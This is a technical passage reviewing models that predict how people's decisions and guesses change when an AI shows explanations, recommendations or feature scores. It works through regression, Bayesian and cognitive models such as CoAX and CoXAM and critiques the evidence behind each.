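Once a few hundred people have made decisions with explanations on the screen, a designer can fit a response model to their choices and no longer needs a stand-in for them. The simplest model worth fitting is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(b_0 + b \cdot x + g\,m + k\,e), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of case features, $m$ is the AI's output if the screen shows it, and $e$ is 1 for people who see the explanation and 0 for people who don't. The fitting procedure chooses the weights $b_0$, $b$, $g$ and $k$ that give the lowest log loss on the recorded decisions. The sum in brackets is the log-odds of a yes, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of yes to the chance of no. $\sigma$ turns the log-odds into a probability, so log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of a yes.

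### Letting the effect vary by case

In this model, the explanation adds the same amount $k$ to the log-odds of yes in every case. The change in probability is smaller when the probability is near 0 or 1, because $\sigma$ is flatter there. If $k$ is 0.6, a 50% chance of yes becomes 65% and a 5% chance becomes 9%. But the explanation always changes the probability in the same direction, whereas many explanations make yes more likely in some cases and less likely in others. For example, highlighting HbA1c should make people more likely to say yes when the patient's level is high and less likely when it is low.

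Suppose half the patients have a high level ($x = 1$) and half a low one ($x = -1$), and the log-odds of a yes equal $x$ without a highlight. The highlight adds 0.8 to the log-odds for patients with a high level and subtracts 0.8 for those with a low one.

| HbA1c | Yes without highlight | Yes with highlight | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73.1% | 85.8% | +12.7 |
| Low | 26.9% | 14.2% | −12.7 |

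The average effect is zero, so the regression sets $k$ to zero and predicts that the highlight changes nothing for anyone. The remedy is an interaction, an extra input that multiplies the explanation by the case feature:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(b_0 + b\,x + k\,e + r\,e\,x)$$

With $r = 0.8$, this model reproduces the table exactly.

Estimating interactions takes a lot of data. A model that multiplies each of six possible highlights by each of six features has 36 extra weights, so a sensible first model includes only the six products that pair a highlight with its own feature. The data must also include similar cases with and without the highlight. If the system highlights HbA1c only when it is high, the regression can't separate the effect of the highlight from the effect of the high level.

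### Separate baselines for people and cases

Some people say yes more readily than others, and some cases get more yes answers. A mixed-effects logistic regression gives each person and each case its own baseline and assumes the baselines follow a bell curve. If someone has made only a few decisions, the model keeps their baseline close to the average.

Spillner and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the drop-out decisions in which the AI contradicted a person's first choice. The model gave odds ratios of 6.5 for text, 4.9 for a bar chart (95% interval 1.2 to 20.7) and 1.5 for highlights (0.6 to 3.4). The researchers describe people who saw the text as "6.5x as likely to switch", but 6.5 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 40% of people switch when they see only the AI's suggestion, the odds of switching are 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 6.5 gives 4.3, or an 81% chance,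 so people who saw the text would be about twice as likely to switch.

The model also lets the explanation's effect vary with a person's experience of AI, but not with the case. For people with that experience, the text's odds ratio is multiplied by 0.28 (0.09 to 0.88), which lowers it from 6.5 to 1.8. Each of the 15 student profiles has its own baseline rate of switching, but the text adds the same amount to the log-odds for all of them. The model also holds reading time constant, so the 6.5 may leave out part of the text's effect.

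### Starting from unaided decisions

A regression can predict aided decisions without modeling how people would have decided alone. The framework that Li and colleagues fitted to their diabetes data starts with the unaided decision and then estimates how each kind of help changes it.

The unaided rule is a logistic regression with weights $w$ on the case features, which all run from 0 to 1:

$$H(x; w) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$$

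People weigh the features differently, so the framework uses a normal distribution over sets of weights instead of a single set. Li and colleagues fitted the distribution to the decisions of the 53 people who had no help. The exact distribution is too hard to compute, so they used variational inference, which finds the normal distribution closest to it. To predict a stranger's decision, the framework averages $H$ over the distribution and predicts yes if the average is above 0.5. The predictions were correct for 67.3% of unaided decisions in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

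When the AI gives a recommendation straight away, the framework shifts the weights:

$$P(\text{yes}) = H\big(x;\; w + (2m-1)\,c\,t\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the AI recommends yes and 0 if it recommends no, and $c$ is its stated confidence. The list $t$ has one number per feature, all with the same sign. Positive numbers mean the person moves towards the AI's answer, and negative numbers mean the person distrusts the AI and moves away from its answer.

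Suppose a person's weights on two features are 2 and −2.5, and both features equal 1 for a patient. The log-odds are −0.5, so the probability that the person says yes without the AI is 0.38. If $t$ is 0.5 for both features and the AI recommends yes with 80% confidence, each weight rises by 0.4. The log-odds become 0.3 and the probability 0.57, so the predicted decision switches to yes. If the AI recommends no with the same confidence, the probability falls to 0.21.

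When people answer first and then see the AI's recommendation, the framework discards every set of weights that would have produced a different first answer. It then applies one shift if the AI agreed with the person and a different one if the AI disagreed.

### Highlights as a shift of attention

For highlights with no recommendation, the framework splits the features into two groups and applies the unaided rule to each:

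$$P(\text{yes}) = d\,H(\text{highlighted features}) + (1-d)\,H(\text{remaining features})$$

The number $d$, between 0 and 1, describes how much attention the person gives to the highlighted features. Suppose the system highlights the first feature in the two-feature example. That feature alone gives $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, and the other alone gives $\sigma(-2.5) = 0.08$. The probability of yes is 0.64 for someone with $d = 0.7$ and 0.40 for someone with $d = 0.4$, so only the person with $d = 0.7$ switches from no to yes.

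The formula gives odd results in other cases, because no single value of $d$ represents a person who ignores the highlights. The table keeps the highlighted feature the same and varies how much the remaining feature adds to the log-odds.

| Highlighted feature adds | Remaining feature adds | Unaided | $d = 0.4$ | $d = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2.5 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
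| +2 | +1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

In the last two rows, highlighting a feature that points to yes makes yes less likely at both values of $d$. This happens because the formula computes a separate probability from each group of features, and when both features point the same way, each alone gives a less certain prediction than the two together. Even full attention to the highlighted feature gives a probability of only 0.88 in the last row. The predicted decision is still yes in both rows, so this hardly matters if the model is judged on accuracy, but the explanation effect is a difference between probabilities, and here it has the wrong sign.

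One way to avoid the problem would be to strengthen the highlighted features inside the unaided rule:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot x + r\,(\text{what the highlighted features add})\big)$$

At $r = 0$ the highlights have no effect, and at $r = 0.5$ the probability in the first row rises from 0.38 to 0.62. This model is the earlier regression with an interaction between case and explanation, except that the unaided weights come from other people. It would be easy to test on the same data.

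### How well the framework predicted decisions

The experiment had 202 participants after exclusions. Of these, 53 had no help, 50 immediately saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, 53 saw a recommendation after giving their own answer, and 46 saw only the two highlights, which the researchers chose with SHAP. The AI was right for 87% of patients. Li and colleagues fitted the shift separately for each person on a random half of their 30 decisions and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with five random splits and compared the framework with several standard models.

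| Help | Log loss, logistic regression | Log loss, framework | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation at once | 0.522 | 0.435 | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| Recommendation after a first answer | 0.446 | 0.413 | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Highlights only | 0.549 | 0.563 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

The framework clearly did better for recommendations. For highlights alone, logistic regression was slightly ahead on both measures. The difference in accuracy is about nine of the 690 decisions in each test, so the two are practically tied. The framework did better on the F1 score (0.791 against 0.767), which balances missed yes answers against false ones. Still, the paper's general claim that its framework outperforms other models doesn't hold for explanations.

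The tie is disappointing because the framework should have clearly outperformed the logistic regression. Li and colleagues fitted the logistic regression from scratch for each person, so it had to learn about a dozen weights from 15 decisions. The framework had already learned from the group how people decide without help, and for highlights it had to learn only one number per person. The oddities of the attention formula may partly explain why it did no better.

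The result for recommendations is also harder to interpret because the framework had already learned from other people's data. Li and colleagues found that logistic regression got much worse with less training data while the framework hardly changed, which suggests that much of the framework's advantage comes from this earlier learning. Comparing the framework with a mixed-effects regression, which also shares information between people, would have been a fairer test of whether the shifts themselves are realistic.

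All of these scores concern the final decision. Everyone in the highlights group saw the same two highlights for a given patient, so the data don't compare different highlights on the same case. The framework can predict what would happen if age and gender were highlighted instead of HbA1c and glucose, but this experiment can't test that prediction. The framework also has no formula for a recommendation and an explanation shown together, although many real systems show both.

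### Does thinking style change the effect?

Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Li and colleagues classified participants as intuitive if they got none right, moderately reflective if they got one or two right, and reflective if they got all three right. They then compared the sizes of the fitted shifts across the three groups.

Recommendations influenced reflective people significantly more than they influenced the other two groups, both when the AI gave its answer at once and when it agreed with a person's first answer. When it disagreed with the first answer, the groups didn't differ significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people think more about the recommendations and may have noticed that the AI was usually right.

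The order changed for highlights. Intuitive people had significantly higher values of $d$ than moderately reflective people. The paper's introduction describes this as a larger effect on intuitive than on reflective people, but the difference between those two groups was small and not significant. Only 46 people saw highlights, so each group was probably small.

Another reason for caution is that the framework uses one distribution of unaided rules for everyone. If a person always relies on HbA1c and glucose, and those values are usually highlighted, that person will get a high $d$ even without looking at the highlights. The gap between intuitive and moderately reflective people could therefore reflect how they judge patients on their own. Fitting the unaided rules separately for each thinking style would help, and is possible because the unaided group also took the test.

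### Weighing gains and losses

*Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?* (Wang, Lu and Yin, 2022) modelled the choice to accept a recommendation as a comparison of expected gains. The 404 participants each judged whether 40 borrowers would default, with an AI's recommendation and confidence figure. They earned 10 points for each correct judgement and lost either 5 or 20 for each wrong one, depending on their group.

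Let $c$ be a person's belief that the recommendation is right, and $\beta$ the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the reward for a correct one. The expected gain is $c - \beta(1-c)$ from accepting and $(1-c) - \beta c$ from rejecting. In the main version of the model, the chance of accepting depends on the difference:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\lambda\,(1+\beta)(2c-1)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the person's sensitivity to gains and losses.

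The belief $c$ can combine the AI's confidence with the person's own view. In one version, the person multiplies the two sets of odds. If the AI is 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) and the person gives the same answer a 40% chance (2 to 3), the combined odds are 8 to 3, or 73%. In the version that fitted best, both figures move towards 50% before the person combines them, and people are more willing to accept a recommendation they already agreed with. Wang and colleagues had no record of participants' own views of these loans, so they predicted them with a neural network fitted to the judgments of 211 other people who had assessed loans alone.

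Models that left out the person's own view predicted worse than logistic regression. The best model that included it only matched logistic regression on average, though its scores varied less between test groups. These tests held out all of a person's decisions, so they cover new users, unlike the tests of the diabetes framework. The utility model's main benefit is that its parameters can be interpreted. For example, they show that people gave the AI's answer less credence and relied more on their own judgement when the penalty was higher.

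The model has no input for an explanation, so it predicts the same response to a convincing rationale and a poor one. In this model, an explanation could act on the person's belief that the AI is right or on their own view. Wang and colleagues propose that a model with explanations should include whether the person's reasons match the AI's. That would be useful, but it requires data on people's reasons as well as their choices.

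### Trust that changes between decisions

The models so far treat each decision separately. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of a few unobserved states and can move to another after each decision. In the study, 245 participants judged whether each of 20 other people earned more than $50,000 a year, with recommendations from an AI that was right about exactly 15 of them. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

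The model has three parts. The first gives the chance that a person starts in each state, based on their background and the first case. The second gives the chance of moving between states, based on the current case and how the last recommendation turned out. The third gives the chance of accepting a recommendation in each state. A model with three states fitted the data best, and the researchers labelled the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted the AI's recommendations.

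The model predicted individual decisions by people outside its training data better than logistic regression, two more flexible machine-learning models, a utility model and an older model of trust. Removing the feedback from the model reduced its accuracy more than removing the case features did. A person at medium trust who accepted a recommendation was 11.5 percentage points less likely to drop to low trust if the recommendation turned out right than if it turned out wrong.

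At low trust the pattern reversed. Someone who accepted a recommendation that proved right was 19 percentage points more likely to stay at low trust than someone who accepted one that proved wrong. This doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of trust well, and the states may partly capture other habits. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that early studies also measured trust by whether people relied on the AI. A state inferred this way can help predict decisions even if the person wouldn't recognise it as their attitude.

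This model also omits explanations, which the researchers leave to future work. If an explanation changes a person's trust, it could also affect later decisions, and a model that considers one decision at a time would attribute part of the effect to the wrong explanation. The hidden-trust model could account for this if it let explanations affect the chance of moving between states. But it requires feedback after every decision, and in medicine or lending the outcome may take years.

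### Mixtures of user types

*Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) replaces the utility model's average decision-maker with several types and models every decision as a blend of them. Each type has its own unaided rule, perceived penalty $\beta$ and sensitivity $\lambda$. Selecting the number of types with a statistical criterion that penalises complexity gave two each for diabetes and income predictions, and three for loans.

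On the loan data, the model had a log loss of 0.491, compared with 0.515 for logistic regression. On the income data it had 0.656, compared with 0.704 for the best alternative, although logistic regression predicted slightly more decisions correctly. The diabetes result does not seem reliable enough to use. Five of its log-loss figures have counterparts in the 2024 framework's delayed-recommendation results, and all five match to the third decimal. The papers tested different models on different splits, and in one case the matching figure belongs to a different baseline, so a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

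Lu and colleagues report that types with a higher perceived penalty are also more sensitive to gains and losses. But with expected gains of the form above, penalty and sensitivity affect the chance of accepting only through the product $\lambda(1+\beta)$. Decisions alone can therefore show that acceptance rises more steeply with confidence for some types than for others, but not whether a higher perceived penalty or greater sensitivity explains the difference.

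The model infers how people would decide alone, so researchers don't need a separate group of unaided participants. In the loan and diabetes tasks, its inferences were nearly as accurate as those of a model fitted to real unaided decisions, and more accurate when few such decisions were available.

The types have limited use for adapting explanations to individuals. The model predicts a new decision by finding similar cases in the training data and using the blend of types that fitted them. It doesn't use the person's earlier decisions, so two people who see the same case and recommendation get the same prediction. It also doesn't take the explanation as an input. To predict which users a text explanation would mislead, a designer would need to infer types from each person's history and model each type's response to the explanation separately.

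### Explanations that arrive one at a time

Later models take richer explanations as input. Li and Yin used neural response models when they altered feature scores to steer people, and Shu and colleagues fitted a response model to written hints.

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) modelled how a person's decision develops as they read a series of comments. Participants predicted incomes or reoffending with the help of an AI's recommendation. GPT-4 had written a comment on each feature of the case, for instance that ten years of education might be slightly too little for a high-earning job. Participants read the comments one at a time in random order and marked whether they agreed with each. They had to read one to three comments before they could decide, and could then read more if they wished.

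The response model represents a person's current view as a hidden state, $h$. The case and the recommendation set the first state, and each comment $r_t$ and reaction $a_t$ then update it:

$$h_0 \sim P(h_0 \mid x, m), \qquad h_t \sim P(h_t \mid h_{t-1}, r_t, a_t), \qquad y \sim P(y \mid h_T)$$

The final decision $y$ depends only on the last state. The earlier framework used one number for attention to all highlights. This model can learn that a comment on education affects people differently from a comment on age, and that a comment's effect depends on what they have already read.

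The data are also better suited to estimating the effects of explanations. The comments were in random order, so different people read different comments on the same case, a comparison the highlights experiment lacked. The randomisation isn't perfect, because people chose when to stop after the required number of comments, and those who were already convinced may have stopped early.

In cross-validation, the model correctly predicted 74% of decisions about income and 71% of decisions about reoffending. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a simpler model for comparison. Predicting that people always follow the AI might be nearly as accurate, so these figures alone don't show that the comments improved the predictions.

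One of the model's inputs is also whether the person agrees with the comment, which nobody knows until the person has read it. Designers most need a prediction before then. To predict a comment's effect in advance, the researchers assumed that agreement and disagreement were equally likely. This was crude, because people surely agree with some comments far more often than with others, and the recorded reactions could have supplied a better estimate.

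## Modelling how people reason with an explanation

A statistical response model learns which answers tend to follow which explanations, without describing how people get from one to the other. Some researchers instead write down a procedure that a person might follow, such as comparing the explanation with their own reasons or adding up its scores, and calculate the probability of each answer from it. Most of these models predict forward simulation, a person's guess of what the AI will output, rather than the person's own decision, so they don't directly give the explanation effect on a decision. But someone deciding with an AI's help also has to interpret the explanation, and researchers have studied that interpretation most closely in guessing tasks.

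Some accounts of reasoning don't give probabilities. CUE, the model in *See What I Mean?* (2025), divides understanding an explanation into perception, comprehension and interpretation, and links these to how legible, readable and interpretable the explanation is. A designer could use it as a checklist, but it can't be scored against people's answers.

### Expecting the AI to agree

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) modelled how people interpret saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification. They propose that people start by expecting the AI to classify an image as they would themselves. When people see a saliency map, they are proposed to compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and to shift their expectation towards the answer whose map it most resembles.

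The theory combines the two steps with Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $e$ the saliency map and $c$ a possible AI output. $P(c \mid x)$ is the share of people who expect that output without seeing a map. The other term depends on how similar the AI's map is to $e_c$, the map people would draw for $c$:

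$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}(e, e_c))\big]$$

The similarity is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. To compute it, Yang and colleagues multiply the maps pixel by pixel, add up the results, and divide by the square root of each map's sum of squares. They fit only one number, $\lambda$, which controls how quickly people discount an answer as the maps become less alike. The exponential form comes from a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 for how people generalise from one thing to another.

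When there are only two possible answers, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{log-odds with the map} = \text{log-odds without it} + \lambda\,(\text{sim}_1 - \text{sim}_2)$$

Suppose 30% of people expect the AI to label a picture "quill" and 70% expect "toaster". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.8 to the map people would draw for a quill and 0.3 to the one they would draw for a toaster. If $\lambda$ is 4, the odds of "quill" rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the predicted share of people who guess "quill" rises to 76%.

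This model is a logistic regression with a single weight for the explanation. The theory determines its input by reducing a map of thousands of pixels to one difference in similarity.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images, of which the AI had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each image, participants chose which of two labels the AI had given, one of which was always the true label. One group of 41 people saw no maps, and another group of 46 saw them. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the regions they thought mattered for each label, and the researchers used the averages of these outlines as people's own maps.

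Without a saliency map, people guessed that the AI had given the true label 73% of the time. The maps made their guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The theory predicted a gain of 12 points and a loss of 2, without using information about whether the AI was right. An earlier experiment with 631 people, in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), also found that explanations helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right.

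Across the images, the predicted accuracy of people's guesses had a correlation of 0.86 with their observed accuracy. This overstates how well the theory predicts the effect of a map, because each prediction starts from what people guessed without one. A better test compares the theory with a version that ignores the map and therefore predicts no effect. When Yang and colleagues made the prediction for each image with $\lambda$ fitted to the other 88, the theory's mean squared error was 0.014 lower than that version's (95% interval 0.004 to 0.024).

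The maps changed the accuracy of guesses by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, so predicting no effect gives a mean squared error of about 0.035. The theory removes about 40% of this error, which is a substantial improvement, although the interval runs from 11% to 68%. Some of the remaining error is noise from the small groups. This is some of the best evidence that researchers can predict the change an explanation causes, though the change here is in people's guesses about the AI.

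The method needs a lot of human data for each image. For a designer with one map per image, testing the maps directly would take less work, but the same outlines can be reused to compare any number of maps for those images. The outlines also represent a consensus. To remove inattentive participants, Yang and colleagues excluded 103 of the 240 people who drew outlines because their outlines differed too much from the average. Some of those people may have been paying attention but had a different view of what mattered.

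### Remembering cases and adding up scores

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) modelled how people use scores to guess an AI's output from a table of five features. Some people saw feature attributions, with coloured bars showing which output each feature pushed the AI towards. Others saw importance scores, which showed how much features had supported the AI's output but not what that output was.

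The researchers first asked 20 university students to think aloud while guessing an AI's decisions, such as whether it would label a wine Type 1 or Type 2. They found that the students used four strategies.

| Strategy | What the person does | Seen with |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | Relies on a few features that seem to matter in general | No explanation, or importance scores the person ignores |
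| Salient features | Looks at the features with the highest scores and recalls cases with similar values | Importance scores |
| Summing | Adds up the scores for and against each output | Importance scores and attributions |
| Score patterns | Looks for patterns in the scores and ignores the feature values | Importance scores |

The last strategy is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. One student reasoned that a wine was Type 1 whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol.

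All the strategies except summing work by recalling earlier cases. CoAX gives each remembered case a weight:

$$S = \frac{\exp(-\alpha d)}{\sqrt{t}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the remembered case and the new one, $t$ is the time since the person saw the remembered case, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the person favours close matches. The chance of guessing an output is that output's share of the total weight. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10, and a person remembers a Type 1 wine seen one time unit ago, at a distance of 0.2, and a Type 2 wine seen four units ago, at a distance of 0.1. Their weights are 0.135 and 0.184, so the person has a 58% chance of guessing Type 2. The older wine counts for more because it is a closer match. The person forgets any case older than a limit that CoAX fits for each person.

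The strategies differ in which features they use to calculate distance. A person who uses fixed features compares the same few every time, while one who uses salient features compares those with the highest scores in the current case. For score patterns, CoAX measures the distance between the scores themselves.

For summing, the formula is

$$P(\text{Type 2}) = \sigma\Big(\zeta \sum_r a_r y_r\Big)$$

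where $a_r$ is the size of a feature's score, $y_r$ is +1 if the feature points to Type 2 and −1 if it points to Type 1, and $\zeta$ is the person's sensitivity to the total. Say alcohol has a score of 0.5 towards Type 2, and two other features have scores of 0.2 and 0.1 towards Type 1. The total is 0.2, and with $\zeta = 3$ the chance of guessing Type 2 is 65%. Attributions show these directions on the screen. With importance scores, the person has to recall which output similar values went with before. Someone who gets the direction of alcohol wrong has only an 8% chance of guessing Type 2.

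Bin Rawshan and colleagues then recruited 335 people online, each of whom worked with data on wine, incomes or forests. In each of two sessions, people practised on 10 cases with feedback, then made 18 guesses with their explanation on the screen and 18 without it. A control group never saw explanations. The researchers fitted the strategies to each set of 18 answers and kept the strategy that scored best for that set.

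When shown attributions, participants seemed either to sum them or to answer at random. Their strategies varied much more with importance scores. Depending on the data set, 37% to 39% summed the scores, 18% to 37% used salient features, and 22% to 35% relied on fixed features and ignored the scores. Across the whole experiment, random guessing best described 14.2% of participants. These shares are rough because different strategies often lead to the same guess, and 18 answers are not many for telling them apart.

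The table shows how much more accurately people guessed with an explanation than the control group did, and the same difference for participants simulated with CoAX.

| Data | Explanation | Gain for people, in points | Gain in CoAX, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Attributions | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Income | Importance scores | +11.7 | +16.9 |
| Forest | Attributions | +36.7 | +40.6 |
| Forest | Importance scores | +3.7 | +8.8 |
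| Wine | Attributions | +22.5 | +16.1 |
| Wine | Importance scores | +4.1 | +1.0 |

Attributions helped so much because the sum of the bars nearly reveals the AI's output, as LIME scores did in one of the SimEvals tasks. The gain was largest on the forest data, the only data explained with SHAP, whose scores are designed to be added up. Importance scores helped significantly only on the income data.

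The gains simulated by CoAX differ from the observed gains by 4 points on average, compared with 16 for a prediction of no effect. But the researchers had fitted the simulated participants' strategies and parameters to the same experiment. The match therefore shows that CoAX can reproduce these effects, but we don't know whether it could have predicted them.

### Does CoAX fit better than its rivals?

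The researchers compared CoAX with three standard machine-learning models, using log loss and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises a model for each parameter it fits:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L = k \ln n + 2n \times \text{log loss}$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ the number of answers and $L$ the probability the model gave to all the answers together. A lower score is better. With 18 answers, each parameter adds 2.9 points. The strongest competing model for attributions was a small neural network.

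| Explanation | Log loss, network | Log loss, CoAX | BIC, network | BIC, CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.47 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| Importance scores | 0.60 | 0.38 | 27.4 | 25.8 |
| Attributions | 0.43 | 0.31 | 21.3 | 25.7 |

CoAX has the lowest log loss throughout. For attributions, its BIC is clearly worse than the network's, although the paper marks CoAX's BIC as the best.

The BIC figures also can't all be right. The paper's appendix lists three fitted parameters for each strategy. With a log loss of 0.31 and 18 answers, that gives a BIC of about 19.8, which would be better than the network's. The published 25.7 would require five parameters. Random guessing, which has no parameters, has a BIC of 25.0, lower than all three of CoAX's averages. Since it was one of the options and the researchers kept whichever strategy had the lowest BIC, no average should be above 25.0.

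The log loss comparison is uneven. The researchers trained the other models on the AI's outputs for the 10 practice cases and used human answers only to tune a few settings, such as network size. They fitted CoAX directly to the human answers and then scored it on those same answers, so it was likely to do better.

BIC corrects for this kind of advantage only by counting parameters. *Assessing the practical differences between model selection methods* points out that such counts leave out how much flexibility a model's form gives each parameter. BIC also adds no penalty for choosing the best of several strategies after seeing the answers. A fairer test would fit CoAX to each person's first session and compare its score on the second with that of a logistic regression trained on the same human answers. The experiment already has the data for this.

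### Trading accuracy for time

CoAX assigns each person one strategy for a whole set of answers. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the same researchers, presents CoXAM. In this model, a person can change strategy from case to case, depending on how likely each strategy is to succeed and how long it takes.

The explanations in this study described the AI as a whole, so they were the same for every case. Weights gave a number to multiply each feature by before adding the results. Rules were decision trees, such as one that first checks whether a wine's alcohol is above 11% and then checks its vinegar taint. From interviews with 24 students, the researchers identified three ways of guessing the AI's output: doing approximate arithmetic with the weights, judging by a general sense of which features matter, and following the tree.

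Students also did a counterfactual task, in which they changed one feature to flip the AI's output. They worked backwards from the weights, either by calculation or by intuition, or moved a value across one of the tree's thresholds. Some repeated a change they had made before.

For guesses based on weights, CoXAM measures how clearly the evidence points one way:

$$E = \frac{\big|\sum_r w_r x_r\big|}{\sum_r |w_r x_r|}$$

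where $w_r$ is a feature's weight and $x_r$ its value. Contributions of +3, −1 and −1 give $E = 0.2$, and if all three had the same sign, $E$ would be 1. The chance that a person answers in the direction of the evidence, and the time this takes, are

$$P = \sigma\Big(\frac{2aE}{s^2}\Big), \qquad T = \frac{a}{E}\tanh\Big(\frac{aE}{s^2}\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the noise in the person's thinking and $a$ is how much effort they put in. The formulas come from the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a limit. With $E = 0.2$ and $s = 1$, raising $a$ from 1 to 3 increases $P$ from 60% to 77%, but the decision takes about eight times as long. CoXAM adds one second for each item the person reads and two seconds for each calculation.

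The value of a strategy is then

$$V = P(\text{success}) - \gamma\,T$$

where $\gamma$ is how much the person values a second. Suppose one strategy is right 75% of the time and takes 11 seconds, and another is right 73% of the time and takes 9. A person who thinks a second is worth more than one percentage point of accuracy should choose the faster one.

People can't know beforehand how well each strategy will work, so CoXAM uses a small neural network that learns by trial and error which to choose. The researchers first trained it on four other data sets to stand in for a person's past experience. They then fitted three numbers to each participant's guesses: the noise, the value of time and how easily the person forgets. For the counterfactual task, they replaced the noise with how far past the apparent threshold a person moves a value.

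### When rules work better than weights

The main experiment had 340 participants. Each made 40 guesses about either wines or mushrooms, with the explanation shown for some and hidden for others, and then made 40 counterfactual changes. The explanations they saw were rules, weights or a random mixture of both.

The better format depended on the data and the task. When people guessed about mushrooms with the explanation on the screen, they were right 78.7% of the time with rules and 65.6% with weights. When they guessed about wine from memory, they did better with weights, at 72.3% compared with 63.9% for rules. In the counterfactual task, where people tried to change the AI's output, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules for wine, but the formats did not differ significantly for mushrooms.

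Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushroom data because the relationships in it are less linear. The tree for that data was also slightly smaller, which may have made it easier to follow. Rules seem hard to remember. On both data sets, people who had learned from rules guessed much better with the tree in front of them than without it, while people who had learned from weights did about as well either way. A designer choosing a format should therefore consider whether people will still have the explanation when they need it.

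For guesses, CoXAM reproduced the average accuracy of the 12 experimental groups well, with a correlation of 0.91 and a typical error of 1.8 points. For counterfactual changes, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points. As with CoAX, the simulations used parameters fitted to the same people the simulations were compared with.

CoXAM fits individuals less well. For 40 guesses, a coin toss has a BIC of 55.5. CoXAM's averages range from 48.8 to 54.1, which is only slightly better with the penalty for its parameters included. Nearly all the rival models did worse than a coin toss, so beating them is less impressive. The main exception was the decision tree itself, lightly adjusted for human error, which had a better BIC than CoXAM for people who saw rules about mushrooms (47.1 compared with 52.5).

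For counterfactual changes, CoXAM and a simple rule that people choose features in proportion to their average SHAP scores are about equally good at predicting which feature people would change. The paper reports that CoXAM was best, but its BIC figures there include no penalty for fitted parameters. With the usual penalty for three parameters, the simple rule does better in four of the six groups. One of the three mainly affects how far people move a value, and without it in the count, CoXAM is narrowly ahead in all six.

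### People who failed the comprehension check

The CoAX experiment excluded 165 of 500 recruits (33%) and the CoXAM experiment excluded 300 of 640 (47%) for failing questions about how to read the screen. The questions were not difficult. One asked people to select the two most important features from a bar chart of importance scores.

As with attention checks, the people who remain may respond to an explanation more than its real users would. If an explanation made guesses 20 points more accurate among people who pass and had no effect on those who fail, the average gain across all recruits would be about 13 points in the CoAX experiment and 11 in the CoXAM one. The figures for strategies have the same limitation. The share of people who ignore importance scores would probably be higher without the check.

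Screening can also make the comparison between groups unfair. If CoAX's control group had to answer only the questions about the basic screen, the groups with explanations had to pass a stricter test. Those groups would then contain a larger share of careful people, which would account for part of their advantage. Giving every recruit the same questions before assigning them to a group would avoid the problem, and a separate analysis of those who fail would show how the explanation affects them.

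### From guesses to decisions

CoXAM's trade-off between success and time also applies to people's own decisions. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh benefits and drawbacks when they choose whether to accept an AI's answer or engage with the task. Engaging means either doing the task alone or checking the AI's answer, perhaps with an explanation.

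As an example of CoXAM's formula for value, suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, accepting its answer takes no time, and each second spent offsets one percentage point of accuracy. Accepting then has a value of 0.75. Checking the answer without an explanation takes 30 seconds and leads to the right decision 90% of the time, for a value of 0.60, so the person accepts. If an explanation cuts the checking time to 10 seconds, the value of checking rises to 0.80 and the person checks. If it cuts the time only to 25 seconds, the value is 0.65 and the person still accepts.

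On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking sufficiently easier. Vasconcelos et al. suggest that many earlier experiments found no reduction because their explanations did not make it easier to engage with the task. Before testing an explanation, designers can therefore measure how long people take to spot a wrong answer with and without it. But the account doesn't cover people who find an explanation convincing and accept it without checking, which seems to be common with written rationales.

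A fuller model would need to represent both what the person thinks the right answer is and what they think the AI's reasons are. Bin Rawshan and colleagues propose this as a next step for both of their models. The utility models fitted to loan decisions include the person's own view but not the AI's reasons. No one seems to have published a model that includes both and tested it on people's decisions.

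### What would justify the extra assumptions

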